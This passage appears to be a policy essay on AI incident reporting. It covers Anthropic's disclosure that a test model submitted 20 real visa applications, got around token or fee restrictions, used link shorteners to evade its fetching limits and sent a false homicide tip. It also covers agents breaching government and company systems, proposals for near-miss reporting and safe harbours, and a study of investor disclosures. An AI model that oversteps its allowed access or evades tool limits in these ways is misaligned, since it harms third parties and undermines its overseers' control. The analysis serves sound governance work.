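The standard would make reports easier to combine, though it will not specify who must report, to whom, or which events are reportable. If 40 insurers reported wrong refusals and all gave the model version, an authority could see in minutes that they shared a fault, but if 20 of them gave only the product's name, somebody would have to call those companies to get the version.

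### Twenty visa applications that nobody asked for

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that no law clearly required it to report. A model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

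*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one application dated from May and 19 from August. The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not compromised or hacked the department's systems. Anthropic discovered this and similar incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

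The next day it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the incidents into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of the model's tool for fetching web pages

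Anthropic said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, and that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers learned of the State Department's involvement from the press.

In another of these incidents, a model sent a false tip in July to the Philadelphia police about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

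Most of the delay in both cases came before Anthropic discovered the incidents. The first application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took between one and two and a half weeks to tell the State Department. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. A deadline that runs from discovery never takes effect for a company that doesn't check what its agents have done, so reporting deadlines need to come with a duty to monitor.

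Other developers have been slower to report incidents they knew about. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

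### What the White House task force asked of developers

The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded to Anthropic on 9 October by demanding full transparency towards the public and the organisations involved, and help for anyone harmed. It then said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, remedy the harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force wrote. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

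The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards). The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Until the task force creates a legal duty to report, a developer that doesn't report is more likely to anger the administration than to be fined.

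NIST, NSA and CISA published the voluntary guidance a day after the meeting. It offers companies channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident as the guidance defines it, since nobody hacked the model or told it to use the live site.

### Sharing information among developers

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as formally notifying a government authority, within a set time, that a qualifying incident has happened. It describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions that can take place before anything has gone wrong. The forum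 runs such an exchange for its members but has no part in mandatory reporting.

Members share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety, and says the details of its implementation and use are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a warning from one developer has led another to fix something.

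Sharing is faster than reporting because a developer can warn its competitors about a new jailbreak without first establishing whether a law applies. But the agreement probably would not cover a model that repeatedly misreads insurance policies, and regulators that do not belong to the exchange learn nothing from it. The forum warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The concern is reasonable, since developers would send fewer warnings if each one counted as an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not justify using the exchange instead of reporting actual harm to the authorities.

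### The argument for reporting near misses and investigating independently

Zaheed Kara argues in a September 2026 brief for GovAI that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report serious AI failures, that independent people investigate them, or that other developers learn from them. The public heard about recent incidents only because researchers, government evaluators, the companies breached or the developers themselves disclosed them. Kara's first proposed remedy is to require companies to report near misses too.

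Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are more common than serious harm. Suppose ten developers share a weakness that lets agents leave their test environments, each has five such escapes a year, and one escape in 100 causes serious harm. An authority that is told only about serious harm will wait two years on average for its first report, and by then it could have received about 100 reports of near misses.

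Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require an outside investigation, and in the United States they have depended on the developer's consent. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR received wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees could give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary, but a less willing developer could offer narrower terms or none. Kara's brief points out that the voluntary investigations after recent incidents left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

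The brief also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data before any investigation and make it easier to establish whose agent took an action. Otherwise, an agency that receives 20 strange visa applications may be unable to find out which company to contact. After an investigation, developers would have to plan repairs, authorities would check that the repairs were made, and the lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

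### Objections about workload and haste

An authority can handle many near-miss reports by grouping those with the same cause, but investigations are harder to group. If each takes eight weeks, as METR's agreement provides, one team can complete about six a year. An authority with five teams could investigate about 30 events a year, so Kara's condition that an event be "sufficiently serious" matters. The authority would need a published rule for choosing which events to investigate, or companies could lobby it to investigate somebody else.

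The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The EU addresses the problem of short deadlines by letting companies submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. The vendor could report the model version and the number of refusals under review on the second day, and explain the cause three weeks later. This works only if authorities do not punish honest early mistakes.

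### Objections about liability, and safe harbours

A candid report may reveal what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which Hoefer observes is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. This has made the concern more pressing. Criminal liability for an agent's hacking is less likely because, as Fischer and Presta explain, the main US computer crime law requires intentional access, which is difficult to attribute to anyone when an agent acts by itself.

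Suppose a regulator could fine the insurer €1 million for a fault and has a 20% chance of finding it unaided. Staying silent would cost the insurer €200,000 on average, while reporting would cost €1 million. A safe harbour that cut the fine to €100,000 for companies that report promptly would make reporting cheaper. The regulator could instead raise the fine for concealed faults to more than €5 million, but a small company might be unable to pay it.

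Kara recommends pilot schemes for such safe harbours. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website.

A badly designed safe harbour could protect companies by making it harder for the people they harmed to get compensation. If it blocked patients' claims, the insurer could report the wrong refusals and keep the money it owed. If it sealed the underlying records, patients might never prove what the insurer knew. The victims of Robodebt won their second settlement largely because such records came out. Reducing the regulator's fine while leaving patients' claims and the original logs untouched would avoid both problems. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent, because a report can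 alert patients' lawyers. A pilot should therefore measure whether reporting increases.

### Objections about secrecy, and the systems that reports miss

Reports can expose weaknesses that attackers could use, or give competitors a developer's technical secrets. An authority can avoid most of these problems by keeping the full report confidential and publishing a shorter one once the weakness is fixed. Anthropic did something similar when it told each agency what had happened on its website and gave the public less detail. But confidentiality can also hide a company's failures from the people they affect.

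Rules for frontier developers also miss harm from models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. Reports of such an attack would have to come from people other than the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that accept reports from users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident.

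### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to tell investors about important problems, but their filings rarely reveal AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed US companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

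| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

After a second look, Chincholikar and Chawla thought one of the three legal cases also identified its incident, which would bring the total to five. The general language was often only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases it matched both the technology and the harm, as when a carmaker mentions that automated driving could injure people. In the other 194 it matched only one.

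To check their searches, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found no missed disclosures. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but even without the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining incidents had no specific or legal disclosure. The study excluded private companies and did not search press releases or earnings calls, where some companies may have said more.

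The result does not mean that the companies broke the law. US securities law generally requires disclosure of information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and the incidents that companies disclosed in their filings tended to have large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise robotaxis. Only two of the 42 incidents rated severe led to a specific or legal disclosure, but the numbers are too small to establish whether severity affects disclosure.

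By this standard the insurer could leave the fault undisclosed. Correcting 330 wrong refusals at €3,000 each would cost about €1 million, which hardly matters to shareholders if the insurer's yearly revenue is €5 billion. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the US securities regulator, which already has a dedicated rule for material cybersecurity incidents, define which AI incidents are material, including systematic model failures and major service outages. A definition like this could bring the faulty update into a listed insurer's filings, but a patient who wants to know whether her own refusal was one of the 330 needs different information from a shareholder who wants to know what the fault cost.
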